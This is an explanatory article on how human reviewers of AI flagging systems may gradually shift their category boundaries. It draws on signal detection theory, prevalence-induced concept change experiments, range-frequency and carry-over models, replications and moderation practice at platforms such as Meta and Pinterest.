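# Drift in Concept Boundaries among Human Reviewers of AI Flagging Systems

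## How human review of flags works and what boundary drift means

Many organisations use software to search very large numbers of items for the few that may need action. Banks use it to look for fraudulent payments, laboratories for cancerous cells, and social media companies for threats. The software is usually a classifier, a program that scores each item by how likely it is to belong to a certain category. A flagging system is a classifier that passes its high-scoring items to human reviewers, who check them. The target category is the class of items that the reviewers have to confirm, such as threats or fraud.

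Reviewers work from a written rule, but no rule settles every case, so each reviewer also has some point at which their verdict changes from "no" to "yes". Over months of work, that point may move without anyone deciding to move it. The organisation would then be enforcing a different rule from the one it wrote. Reviewers' verdicts often become training data, so the next version of the classifier could learn the change too. Evidence on whether this happens, and in which direction, comes from psychology laboratories, a field experiment with paid labellers, medical records and machine-learning practice.

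### From score to training label

Suppose a messaging platform forbids threats of violence. One user writes to another, "I know which train you take", and the classifier scores the message 0.7. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) treats this step as estimating the probability that content violates a given policy. The platform then compares the score with a threshold, which engineers set using a batch of labeled examples. They may aim for a certain precision (the share of flagged items that are violations), recall (the share of violations that the system flags) or cost. If the threshold is 0.6, the message goes to a human reviewer.

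The simplest design uses a single threshold. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) develops a version with two thresholds. Software accepts or rejects the items it can classify confidently, at either end of the scale, and reviewers see only the ambiguous ones in the middle. Facebook and Instagram use a similar arrangement. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a review team.

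The reviewer mostly adds context. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this stage for ChatGPT conversations that touch on violence. Trained staff read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the account's activity over time. They decide whether the user has broken the rules or may commit violence, whether the case needs closer investigation, or whether to dismiss it. On the imaginary platform, a reviewer who opens the thread about the train may find two friends arranging to meet, or a man writing for the ninth time to a woman who has stopped answering.

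The verdict then becomes a label. According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022), reviewers who rule on a post are "simultaneously training and refining our technology". They also record which policy the post violated. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes a similar process as standard across the industry, in which people label content using guidelines and engineers train a model on those labels. It contrasts this with a newer design that puts the written policy directly into a large language model's instructions and needs no labelled training set.

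The newer design still relies on human judgment to check the AI. At Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, a language model now labels the daily samples from which the company estimates how much rule-breaking content users see. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that the company launches such a measure only after checking the model against the majority vote of three people. Meta plans to hand more enforcement to AI and leave the most complex decisions to people. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company tests each new system by comparing it with its most experienced reviewers. Drift in those reviewers' judgment would therefore change the standard the AI has to meet.

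Reviewers see only the review queue, the stream of items that the flagging system sends them. This filtering can greatly change prevalence, the share of items in a stream that belong to the target category. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two researchers independently labelled posts from the social network Bluesky, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged 2.7% of randomly chosen posts unsafe, against 83.7% of the posts that Bluesky's own moderation had picked out. A mixture of software and people had selected the moderated posts, so 83.7% is not the prevalence in a queue that people have not yet reviewed, but it gives an idea of how large the shift can be.

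### Putting a number on the boundary

Suppose a month of messages were arranged by severity, from harmless ones, through insults and dark jokes, to an announced plan to kill. Each reviewer would start counting messages as part of the flagged category at some point along that line. That point is the reviewer's applied boundary, which may differ from the written rule. Boundary drift is a gradual change in the applied boundary that nobody decided on. The boundary can move towards the harmless end, so that the category widens to include dark jokes, or towards the severe end, so that only explicit plans count.

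Psychologists describe such judgments with two numbers from signal detection theory. Both come from the hit rate H, the share of true targets to which the reviewer says yes, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of non-targets to which the reviewer says yes. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, use the usual definitions:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

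c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the reviewer tells threats from other messages, with 0 meaning the reviewer is guessing. The criterion, c, measures how readily the reviewer says yes. It is 0 when the reviewer leans neither way, positive when they lean towards "no" and negative when they lean towards "yes". In the standard picture, harmless messages and threats form two overlapping bell curves along the severity scale. The distance between their peaks is d′, and c is how far the reviewer's cut-off is from the midpoint between those peaks.

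Suppose a queue holds 1,000 messages, 100 of them true threats, and the reviewers have a d′ of 2. With c at 0, they catch 84.1% of the threats and wrongly confirm 15.9% of the other messages, for about 84 correct confirmations and 143 false ones, or 227 in all. If c moves to −0.5 and nothing else changes, the hit rate rises to 93.3% and the false-alarm rate to 30.9%. The reviewers now make about 93 correct confirmations and 278 false ones, or 371 in all. Confirmed flags have risen by more than 60% although the messages are the same, and only nine of the 144 additional ones are real threats. An equal shift in the other direction, to c = +0.5, lowers the total to about 129, and reviewers miss 31 threats instead of 16.

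The totals are so lopsided because harmless messages outnumber threats nine to one. A reviewer who becomes slightly more willing to call a message a threat catches few additional threats, having already caught most of them, but mislabels many more harmless messages.

### Four changes that resemble drift

The monthly count could rise from 227 to 371 because the reviewers' criterion shifted by half a point or because the queue contained more true threats. If the criterion stays at c = 0, the count reaches 371 when the number of true threats in the queue rises from 100 to about 311. A manager who saw the count rise would probably think first that users had become more threatening.

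Dobi and colleagues express measured prevalence as rθ + f(1 − θ), where θ is the true prevalence, r the labeller's hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. Anyone who knows the current r and f can solve for θ. In the example, solving with the new rates recovers the true 10% from 371 confirmations, while using last year's rates gives 31%. The false-alarm rate matters more when the target is rarer. At a true prevalence of 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all measured violations false, so Dobi and colleagues treat sudden increases in measured prevalence as suspect until someone has checked the labels.

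Meta has attributed some rises in its published prevalence figures to real-world events and others to changes in how reviewers label content. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes to events in the world. The figure for adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, but Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says prevalence only "appeared to increase" because the company had changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected the labels on the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) had given the same reason for most of the rise in several categories one quarter earlier. These episodes are not boundary drift, since Meta changed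 the training on purpose, but they show that a change in the labellers can move a published series by roughly half. Meta could name the cause because it had made the change itself, whereas drift would involve no such identifiable event.

An announced policy change also moves the boundary, sometimes overnight. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of the person later responsible for the attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. After human reviewers looked at the account, the company banned it but did not inform the police, because it saw no credible and imminent planning. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister the following February that the company had since made its referral criteria more flexible and would refer the same account if it found it today. This change was deliberate, though, and has an approximate date and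 a written reason.

Such a change can also be measured directly. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how specialists relabel a fixed set of items under the new rule. Because the content has stayed the same, labels that switch between "no" and "yes" show the effect of the policy. Any further shift in reviewers' judgements after that needs another explanation. Training is harder to classify. A company that retrains its reviewers has decided to change their behaviour, but if the boundary ends up further out than the trainers meant, the excess is hard to call policy.

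Reviewers can also be inconsistent. The same reviewer may confirm a message on Monday and dismiss an identical one on Thursday, and two reviewers may disagree about one message on the same day. *Policy-as-Prompt* lists such disagreement among the known weaknesses of human labels, and Tian and colleagues trace much of it to ambiguous policies. When targets are rare, this noise does not cancel out in the totals. If tired or hurried reviewers drop from a d′ of 2 to a d′ of 1 while c stays at 0, they confirm only 69 of the 100 threats but 278 of the harmless messages, and the total number of confirmed messages rises to 347. Inconsistent reviewers raise more false alarms and also miss more threats, whereas reviewers whose category has widened through drift miss fewer.

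The usual check for inconsistency does little to catch drift. Many teams compute Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. The two people who labelled the Bluesky posts reached a high kappa of 0.813. But if a whole team drifts in the same direction, its members still agree with one another and kappa does not change. Tian and colleagues similarly interpret high agreement combined with low correctness as a sign that everyone is making the same mistake.

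Pooling reviewers' votes does not correct boundary drift. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) argue that a bias labellers share will survive a majority vote and can pass into the models that learn from their labels. By their formula, if three independent voters each say yes with probability p, the majority says yes with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). If the share of reviewers who would confirm a borderline message rises from 40% to 60%, the chance of a majority yes rises from 35% to 65%, so the vote makes the shift larger.

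A change in what the classifier sends is the hardest of the four to separate from drift. Suppose the platform installs a better filter that stops passing on the most obviously innocent messages. The queue still holds 100 threats in 1,000 messages, and the threats still average +1 on the severity scale, but the 900 harmless messages now average −0.5 instead of −1. A reviewer whose cut-off stays at exactly 0 will now confirm 84 threats and 278 harmless messages, 362 in all. As a result, d′ falls to 1.5 and c goes from 0 to −0.25. The change in c makes the reviewer look more liberal, but it comes entirely from a shift in the midpoint from which c is measured.

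A falling c in a live queue is therefore weak evidence of drift on its own. It is much stronger evidence when reviewers judge the same items at both times. This is the reason for using anchor items, which stay unchanged and are shown to reviewers again at intervals.

### Categories without a reference answer

All of these calculations assume that somebody knows which 100 messages are the threats. Without that reference answer, a researcher can't calculate the hit rate and false-alarm rate, or the d′ and c derived from them, and can measure only the share of items that get a yes.

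Lyu and colleagues place judgment tasks along a range. At one end are questions with an answer that almost everyone accepts, such as whether a letter is a T or an L, or whether a bag contains a gun. At the other end are questions on which people can reasonably differ, such as whether a dot is blue or a research proposal is unethical. Medical images lie somewhere between, though their reference answers are less certain than they appear. Three specialists had judged the 748 pictures of blood cells used in their study, and all three agreed on 547 (73%).

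Threats belong towards the unclear end. A message such as "someone should teach you a lesson" has no true label to discover, so platforms appoint an authority to decide. Pinterest uses what Tian and colleagues call a golden set, a collection of items that subject specialists have labelled and, where necessary, debated. The labels are meant to express the intent of the written policy. They make it possible to calculate error rates, but those rates measure disagreement with the specialists. If the specialists drifted in step with the reviewers and kept adding new items under their changed view, c would stay flat while the category widened. Leaving old labels unrevised offers some protection.

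Dobi and colleagues report that when specialists at Pinterest re-examine the false positives of the language model that labels the samples, they mostly find material right next to the policy line and seldom find innocent content. Verdicts on such borderline items are the first to change when a boundary moves, and their reference answers are also the most open to dispute.

### What a classifier does to the prevalence that reviewers see

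Much of the interest in drift comes from experiments in 2018 in which people widened a category as its clear examples became rare. Reviewers respond to the items in their queue, and a classifier can make targets such as threats either rarer or more common there. The experiments therefore don't imply that reviewers will start to see threats in harmless remarks whenever a platform installs a classifier.

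In a hypothetical example, 10,000 of a million messages are threats. The classifier at first flags 80% of the threats and 2% of the other messages.

| Situation | Threats in the queue | Other messages in the queue | Prevalence in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8,000 | 19,800 | 29% |
| Deterrence: users send half as many threats | 4,000 | 19,900 | 17% |
| Software removes the 5,000 clearest threats before review | 3,000 | 19,800 | 13% |
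| Lower threshold: the classifier flags 90% of threats and 5% of the rest | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| More precise classifier: it flags 80% of threats and 0.5% of the rest | 8,000 | 4,950 | 62% |

Automatic removal is well documented. Meta says its technology is good at catching repeated violations and obviously extreme content, while people do better with ambiguous cases. Automatic removal lowers the prevalence of threats in the review queue, and because it takes out the most obvious ones, those that remain are debatable. Muric and Minton's two-threshold design also takes out the most obvious non-threats, so the queue may contain almost no easy cases, whatever the prevalence.

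There is much less evidence for deterrence. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports on a count of abusive comments before and after Meta cut back its proactive enforcement in 2025. Direct threats against President Trump rose from 800 to 1,900, and targeted hate rose from 6,900 comments to more than 30,000. The counts do not show whether people wrote more of these comments once they expected no consequences, or wrote as many as before and Meta took fewer down. Meta's own figures for the first months after the change show only small increases in bullying and graphic violence, and little change in most other categories.

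Flagging thresholds rise and fall, often for reasons unrelated to reviewers. O'Leary's letter commits OpenAI to reassessing from time to time the thresholds at which its systems detect possible violence. If a company lowers its threshold after a tragedy, its reviewers will probably catch more of the dangerous cases, but they will also read many more harmless conversations for each dangerous one.

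Greater precision raises prevalence, and Meta provides a documented example. The company has acknowledged that before it began ranking content for its reviewers, they often spent too much time on posts that were minor or clearly within the rules. By 2025 it was using language models to remove posts from review queues when the models were highly confident that nothing was wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) explains that this freed reviewers to focus on content "more likely to violate". In the table, dismissing three out of four harmless messages before review would have the same effect as the more precise classifier.

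Several of these changes usually happen together. If users send half as many threats and the classifier also becomes more precise, as in the last row, the queue holds 4,000 threats and 4,975 other messages. Threats then make up 45% of the queue, up from 29%, even though they have become half as common on the platform. Many companies also mix in test items with agreed answers, known as gold-standard items, which change the proportion again. Epping and colleagues point out that labellers can therefore see a prevalence quite different from the true one.

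Predicting whether reviewers will widen their category requires knowing how prevalence in the queue has changed, not just that a classifier is in use. Even if prevalence has fallen, the direction of the shift is still uncertain, because Lyu and colleagues identify two opposite responses to rarity in experiments. One is prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen the category to include doubtful cases. The other is the low-prevalence effect, in which they say yes less readily and miss more targets.

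## Experiments in which a category widened as its examples became rare

Most of the evidence for widening comes from one experimental design, which Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. A person judges hundreds of items, one at a time, as inside or outside a category. Partway through, the experimenters make clear examples of the category scarce but keep the question the same. If the person then includes borderline items of a kind they excluded earlier, the boundary they apply has widened.

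### Blue dots

In the first of seven studies, 21 Harvard students each judged 1,000 coloured dots. Each dot appeared for half a second, and the student pressed one key for "blue" or another for "not blue". The colours ran in small steps from very purple to very blue, and the researchers split this spectrum at its midpoint into purple and blue halves. One randomly chosen group saw dots from the two halves equally often throughout. For the other group, the share from the blue half was 50% for the first 200 dots, fell to 40%, 28% and then 16% over the next 150, and was 6% for the last 650.

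Students in the stable group judged a given colour the same way at the end as at the beginning. Those who had seen blue dots become rare called more of the in-between dots blue in their last 200 judgments than in their first 200.

The article shows this as a pair of curves and gives no percentages, but a later repeat of the task indicates the size of the effect. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* (Devine, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) reports results for a dot one third of the way from purple to blue. Among young adults for whom blue dots became rare, 19% called this dot blue in the first 200 trials and 73% did in the last 200.

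Levari and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted whether a person would answer yes from the item's colour, the trial number and the person's group. They did not calculate d′ or c, because they held that their questions had no objectively correct answers. Widening appears in this regression as an interaction between all three predictors, meaning that answers change over time in one group but not the other, and the change depends on the colour. In the first study, the interaction coefficient was 12.5 (95% confidence interval 8.9 to 16.1). These coefficients show that a shift happened and allow rough comparisons within a study, but they do not translate directly into a distance along the colour scale.

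| Study | People analysed | Judgments each | Target category | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 1,000 | Blue dots | Prevalence fell from 50% to 6% |
| 2 | 39 | 1,000 | Blue dots | The same fall, with a warning |
| 3 | 91 | 800 | Blue dots | The same fall, with requests for consistency and a bonus |
| 4 | 37 | 800 | Blue dots | The same fall, gradual or sudden |
| 5 | 22 | 1,000 | Blue dots | Prevalence rose from 6% to 50% |
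| 6 | 48 | 800 | Threatening faces | Prevalence fell from 50% to 6% |
| 7 | 84 | 240 | Unethical research proposals | Prevalence fell from 33% to 4% |

The samples are small, though each person supplied hundreds of judgments. The researchers recruited until the end of the academic term and looked at the data only after recruiting everyone, which makes a chance result less likely. They also reported that leaving out a few participants did not change the significance of any result.

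### Warnings, requests and money

The category widened even when people were warned that blue dots would become rarer. Students in Study 1 had heard only that some blocks might contain many blue dots and others few, but in Study 2 the researchers told the decreasing group that blue dots were "going to become less common". A manager who announces that a new filter will make threats rarer in the queue should therefore not expect the announcement to keep reviewers' judgments steady.

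Study 3 tested whether people could keep the boundary fixed if they tried. Prevalence stayed at 50% for one group and fell to 6% for three others. The researchers gave the first of those three the ordinary instructions, asked the second to give the same answer if a dot came up again, and asked the third to do the same while offering a $10 bonus to the five most consistent people in the study. All three of these groups widened their category.

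The three groups did not widen the category equally. According to the supplement, the interaction coefficient was 22.0 with ordinary instructions, 27.8 with the request for consistency, and 15.3 with both the request and the bonus. By this measure, the group offered a chance at the bonus shifted about 30% less than the group with ordinary instructions, and the group given only the request shifted more. The differences are statistically significant, but the 91 students were spread over four groups, and there is no obvious reason why asking people to be consistent should make them less so. The widening found in all three groups therefore deserves more weight than the order of the groups. The incentive was also weak, since most participants could expect to win nothing, so the study does not show how reviewers would behave if their pay or job depended on consistency.

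A sudden fall in prevalence widened the category about as much as a gradual one. In Study 4, one group went through the usual steps down to 6%, and another dropped from 50% to 6% between one dot and the next. The coefficients were 15.9 for the first group and 15.3 for the second, a difference well within chance. The students in the second group did not correct for the drop over the few hundred dots that followed, though an abrupt change might have been easier to notice. Prevalence in a review queue can change just as abruptly when engineers move a threshold or install a new model.

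In Study 5 the researchers instead increased the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, and the students became less likely to call in-between dots blue. So the same process can narrow a category. If a classifier becomes more precise and real threats make up more of the queue, this result suggests that reviewers will start dismissing borderline messages they would once have confirmed.

### From colours to threats and research ethics

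Judging a colour takes an instant and involves no values, so the last two studies used categories closer to those that institutions police. For Study 6, the researchers took the computer-generated faces that earlier raters had found most and least threatening and blended them into a series of 60. The 48 students saw each face for half a second and pressed "threat" or "no threat". When the share of threatening faces fell from 50% to 6%, the students began to identify some faces as threats that they had earlier judged harmless.

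Study 7 most resembles the work of someone who applies a policy. Eighty-four students played members of an institutional review board, the committee that decides whether research on human beings may go ahead. Each read 240 short proposals, averaging about 25 words, and pressed "approve" or "reject" with no time limit. Unlike the students in the other studies, they read text and decided whether to permit something, as a moderator does with a post.

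The researchers first built a scale of ethicality. They wrote 381 proposals and recruited 361 Americans online to rate whether subsets of them should be allowed, from 1 ("definitely not") to 7 ("definitely"). The raters agreed closely on the 15 proposals that all of them saw. For convenience, the researchers called each proposal's average rating its "objective" position, while granting that such ratings are subjective. Proposals averaging above 6 counted as ethical, those above 4 and up to 6 as ambiguous, and those at 4 or below as unethical. The researchers kept the proposals in each group on which raters differed least, which left 113 ethical, 80 ambiguous and 80 unethical.

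One of the ethical proposals would have people list the cities they most want to visit and write about what they would do there. An unethical one would have them lick frozen human faeces and then give them mouthwash. An ambiguous one would give people a plant that causes itching, tell them it is a natural remedy for itching, and record their reaction. A reasonable board member could approve or reject the last proposal, because the harm is slight and temporary but deception is the point of the experiment.

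In the first 96 trials, a third of the proposals were unethical. In the decreasing group, that share then fell in steps to about 4% for the last 72. The researchers compared each student's first 48 decisions with the last 48. In the decreasing group, the first set included about 16 plainly unethical proposals and the last set about two, and students rejected more ambiguous proposals at the end than at the beginning. Students in the stable group, who kept seeing unethical proposals a third of the time, rejected ambiguous ones as often at the end as at the start. Making 240 ethical decisions might make anyone stricter, or just tired and impatient, but neither could explain a change that appeared only where unethical proposals had become rare.

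Study 7 only partly resembles policy review. The students had no written rule and decided for themselves what counted as acceptable, whereas a moderator has a document that defines a threat and perhaps lists examples. A written definition might keep the boundary from shifting, or it might leave the disputed cases just as open, since reviewers already agree on the cases that the text settles. Study 7 does not show which. The students also had no colleagues, no appeals and no supervisor who checked a sample of their decisions, and a wrong rejection harmed no one.

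All seven studies used Harvard students, and each student attended one session. Devine and colleagues put the average gap between items at roughly 0.85 seconds for the dots and 5 seconds for the proposals. At 5 seconds per proposal, students in Study 7 spent about 20 minutes deciding. Reviewers work for months, and longer exposure could deepen the shift, or a night's sleep could undo it. With only one session per student, the experiments do not establish that the widening lasts.

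The experiments also didn't use a classifier. The experimenters set the prevalence, and the students' answers had no effect on what they saw next. Nobody told the students whether they were right, which matters because Lyu and colleagues report that feedback after each judgment can reverse the effect.

### Judging by range and by rank

Why should a purple dot look bluer because blue dots have become rare? The leading explanation is range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in the 1960s. On this theory, people who place an item on a scale combine two comparisons with the other items they have seen:

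J = wR + (1 − w)F

J is the judgment. R is the item's position in the range seen so far, from 0 for the lowest item to 1 for the highest. F is the item's rank, the share of items seen so far that lie below it. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much R counts compared with F.

A moderately hostile message ranks in the middle of the queue if half the messages are worse. If polite messages replace most of the worse ones, the same message ranks as more hostile than nearly everything else the reviewer reads. F therefore rises, and so does J, even if the message's wording and its position between the mildest and most extreme messages stay the same.

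The size of the shift follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose severity runs from 0 to 1, items are spread evenly, w is 0.5, and the reviewer says yes when J exceeds 0.5. An item at position x has R = x and F = x, so J = x and the boundary is at 0.50. Now let only 6% of items come from the upper half, still spread evenly within each half. The other 94% crowd into the lower half, so an item at x in that half outranks a share of 0.94 × x/0.5, or 1.88x, of everything seen. Then

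J = 0.5x + 0.5(1.88x) = 1.44x

which reaches 0.5 when x is about 0.35. The reviewer now says yes to everything above 0.35, including a stretch of the scale that used to get a no.

With the boundary at 0.35, the reviewer says yes to about 35% of the new stream, compared with 6% under the old boundary. Someone who relied on the reviewer's verdicts would conclude that the problem had shrunk by less than a third, from 50% to 35%, when it had shrunk by nearly nine tenths, to 6%. Of every 35 items the reviewer confirms, 29 are ones the reviewer would previously have dismissed.

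The boundary also depends on w, the weight given to range relative to rank. It falls to about 0.27 at w = 0, where only rank counts, and to 0.41 at w = 0.75. At w = 1, where only range counts, it stays at 0.50.

The theory fits the results of Levari and colleagues well. Rising prevalence lowers the rank of middling items and so narrows the category, as in Study 5. Neither a warning nor a request for consistency changes an item's rank. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, count this among the theory's main strengths, because if people compare items with recent ones automatically, they cannot simply decide to stop. The smaller shift among students who could win a bonus counts slightly against the theory, because it suggests that effort may have some influence.

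The formula does not specify how many earlier dots each new dot is compared with. If participants in Study 1 ranked each dot only against recent ones, the relevant prevalence by the end was 6%, which puts the boundary at 0.35. If they ranked it against every dot since the beginning, the prevalence was about 18%, because the early blue dots still counted, and the boundary would be at 0.38. The difference is small over one laboratory session but could be large for a reviewer with two years' experience. Remembering the old mixture of cases would slow any drift in that reviewer's judgments after a change of classifier, while a new recruit would have only the new queue for comparison.

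### Stretching the range

Range-frequency theory also predicts that if rank pushes borderline items upwards, a change in range could push them back down. Adding more extreme examples at the rare end of the scale lowers R for everything else. If the rare items in the worked example still make up 6% of the stream but reach up to 2 instead of 1, an item at x has R = x/2 and the boundary settles at 0.42, which undoes about half of the shift. With w = 0.75, stretching the top of the scale to about 1.4 restores the boundary to 0.50.

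Levari tested this idea in *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change* (2022). As the category became rarer, he extended its range so that ambiguous items kept the same relative position. According to Albrecht and Spektor, this reduced or eliminated the widening. The result supports the theory more strongly than a good fit to the 2018 data would, because it shows that the effect also depends on the range, a factor separate from how rare the category is.

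In review queues, automatically removing the most extreme content both shrinks the range and makes the category rarer. If no item above 0.75 reaches the reviewer and 6% of the remaining items lie above 0.5, the formula with w = 0.5 puts the boundary at 0.31, lower than the 0.35 that rarity alone would produce. Nobody has tested this case experimentally with moderators, but the theory implies that the category is particularly likely to widen in a queue without its most extreme content. It also suggests leaving a few very severe items in the queue as a remedy, though reviewers of violent or abusive material would then see more of the worst content.

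In other experiments, category boundaries also shifted with the items people saw. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract by Mühlbauer, reports two experiments that reproduced the colour shift. Mühlbauer also asked people to judge how similar colours were, without mentioning categories. These judgements changed too when 90% of the colours came from one category, which suggests that context affects how people see colours as well as how they name them. The experiment in *Swiping colors in virtual reality* varied the mean and range of the colours from block to block, and the boundary between two colour categories moved with them.

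In Mühlbauer's comparison, range-frequency theory predicted the time course and size of the shift, but so did criterion-setting theory, in which a person keeps adjusting a cut-off from one judgment to the next. The two theories describe different mental processes, and the colour data do not show which one produces the shift.

### Carry-over from one item to the next

Robert Wilson, a psychologist at the University of Arizona, proposed an explanation in 2018 that also works item by item. When people make a long series of judgments, each one depends slightly on what came just before, and there are two kinds of carry-over. Past items have a contrast effect, so that a middling dot looks bluer after a run of purple ones. Past answers have a repetition effect, in which someone who has just pressed "not blue" several times tends to press it again. Devine and colleagues write Wilson's model in a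 form equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + exp[−(β₀ + β_f f + β_F F + β_C C)])

Here p is the probability of a yes and f is the current item. F is now a weighted sum of past items, not rank as in Parducci's formula, and C is a similar sum of past answers. The most recent items and answers have the most weight, and two other parameters set how quickly the weight decreases for older ones. The four β values measure the person's general leaning and the influence of the current item, past items and past answers.

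When the dots stay at 50% blue, purple and blue dots shift the next judgment in opposite directions about equally often, so the contrast effects cancel out. They no longer cancel when 94% of dots are purple. On the 0–1 scale of the earlier example, the average item then falls from 0.50 to 0.28. If the average of past items has a third as much weight as the present item, and shifts the judgment away from that average, the boundary falls by a third of that drop, to about 0.43. The tendency to repeat earlier answers works against this shift, because mostly purple dots also produce a long run of "not blue" answers. The category widens when contrast has the stronger effect.

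Wilson's account therefore needs no special mechanism to explain why a category widens when its examples become rare. The carry-over is always present, and he could use people's judgments from when prevalence was constant to predict how far they would shift. If the same held for reviewers, a company could estimate in advance who was likely to drift by measuring how much each reviewer's verdicts depend on the preceding item.

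Both explanations have people judging an item against its neighbours, but they have different implications for real work. Carry-over that fades within a few items should weaken when those items are far apart in time. Wilson noticed that the smallest effects in the 2018 data came from the research proposals, where people also took longest over each decision. Devine and colleagues point out that judgments outside the laboratory may be hours, days or months apart. A moderator who clears a post every few seconds is in much the same position as the students. The experiments offer little basis for predicting what will happen to the boundary of an analyst who spends an hour on each suspicious bank account, because that work is much slower.

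### Older adults shifted less

Devine and colleagues ran their study partly to test Wilson's model. They had 60 adults aged 18 to 35 and 60 aged 60 or over judge the dots and the research proposals. Older people tend to repeat earlier responses even after circumstances change, which should make them less likely to widen a category, but they may also rely more on their surroundings than on an internal standard, which should make them more likely to.

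Older adults were less susceptible to this widening than young adults. For the dot a third of the way along the spectrum, the share who called it blue rose from 30% to 58% among older adults and from 19% to 73% among young adults. With the research proposals, the widening was statistically significant only in the younger group. When the researchers fitted Wilson's model to the dot judgments, past answers influenced older adults more, and that influence faded more slowly, as the repetition explanation requires. The fits showed no such difference for the proposals, although the two age groups had behaved differently in that task.

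The older adults also took about 0.2 seconds longer per dot and 2.4 seconds longer per proposal. Ageing may have slowed them down, and the extra time may have let the influence of the previous item fade. If so, spacing items out would help reviewers. The older adults may instead have been trying harder to be accurate or consistent, in which case asking reviewers of any age to take more care might help. The study could not distinguish between these explanations.

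### Body size, and a failed replication

If comparison with recent items is as basic as these theories suggest, the effect should appear wherever people sort things along a scale. Body size is a useful test because people already have strong views about it. In *Changes in the Prevalence of Thin Bodies Bias Young Women's Judgments*, Devine, Germain and colleagues (2022) showed 419 women aged 18 to 28 a series of 800 computer-generated female bodies and asked whether each was overweight. For about half of the women, the share of thin bodies rose from 50% to 94%. Those women came to judge average-sized bodies as overweight more often than women who saw a constant mixture did.

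In 2024, the research group Clearer Thinking ran a replication with 201 women and found no significant effect. The estimated effect was in the same direction as in the original study but much smaller, with an interaction coefficient of 0.53 compared with 3.85.

The replicators do not consider this strong evidence against widening, and their explanation is convincing. The original researchers had divided "thin" from "overweight" images at a body mass index of about 20, well within the normal range. The bodies people disagreed about had an index of roughly 23 to 32, so they all belonged to the group that became rare. Each woman in the changing condition saw only about 12 images from that group in her last 200 trials. One key image, with an index of 23.35, appeared 80 times among 42,600 presentations in the original study and 51 times among 20,000 in the replication. In the original, women called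 it overweight 25% of the time in the changing condition and 10% in the stable condition. In the replication, the figures were 16% and 11%.

The dot experiments did not have this weakness. Most of the ambiguous dots lay in the purple half of the spectrum, which became more common, so the researchers had plenty of observations where the boundary was moving. Anyone who looks for drift among reviewers faces the same problem, because a sample with very few borderline items can miss a real shift.

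In a companion study of young men, *Changes in the prevalence of muscular, but not thin, bodies*, Devine, Germain and colleagues (2025) found that judgments shifted when muscular bodies became more or less common, but not when thin bodies did. Albrecht and Spektor summarise the two body studies as showing an effect in women but not in men, and argue that social expectations may determine where widening occurs. That summary is too simple, because men's judgments did shift for muscularity, which may matter more to them than thinness. Social expectations could still explain the difference between thin and muscular bodies, but a single null result is weak evidence for this, especially since the design used in the study of women could easily have missed an effect.

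### A neural network that did not widen its category

Albrecht and Spektor then tested whether a machine would show the same effect. They used a long short-term memory network, a neural network that processes items in order and carries information forward from earlier ones. Theirs was tiny, with a single memory unit. It read sequences of five numbers between 0 and 1 and learned to sort the last number into an upper or a lower category. In the condition closest to the human experiments, the first 500 training examples came evenly from the whole range, and only 10% of the next 500 came from the upper half.

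On a balanced test, the network did equally well with both categories. On a test where the upper category was rare, it recognised only 61% of that category's members, but 99% of the items it placed there were correct. If the category had widened, the network would have found nearly all the true members and added many false ones. Albrecht and Spektor conclude that the network shifted towards the common category, the opposite of what people do, and that learning from a sequence is not enough to produce the human effect. Larger networks, longer sequences and other training conditions gave similar results.

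The network is less comparable to people than it looks, because it learned from correct labels throughout training, including when the upper category was rare, and went without them only during the test. The students who judged dots were never given correct answers. As Albrecht and Spektor note, a system that learns by reducing its errors can do so by favouring the common category when in doubt, so the result may reflect training with correct labels more than the effect of sequences.

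It is also unclear whether the network's boundary moved at all. Albrecht and Spektor deliberately added noise to the training labels near the midpoint, so a number such as 0.45 belonged to the upper category 27% of the time. If 10% of the test items came from the upper half, about 100 of the 999 should have been members of the upper category, but the published results include 161. The same noisy labelling would add almost exactly that many extra members from just below the midpoint. A network with its boundary still at 0.5 would reject those extra items and so recognise about 60% of the labelled members, which is nearly the reported figure. Either way, the network did not widen its category, but the evidence that it narrowed it is weak.

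## How feedback reverses the effect of rarity

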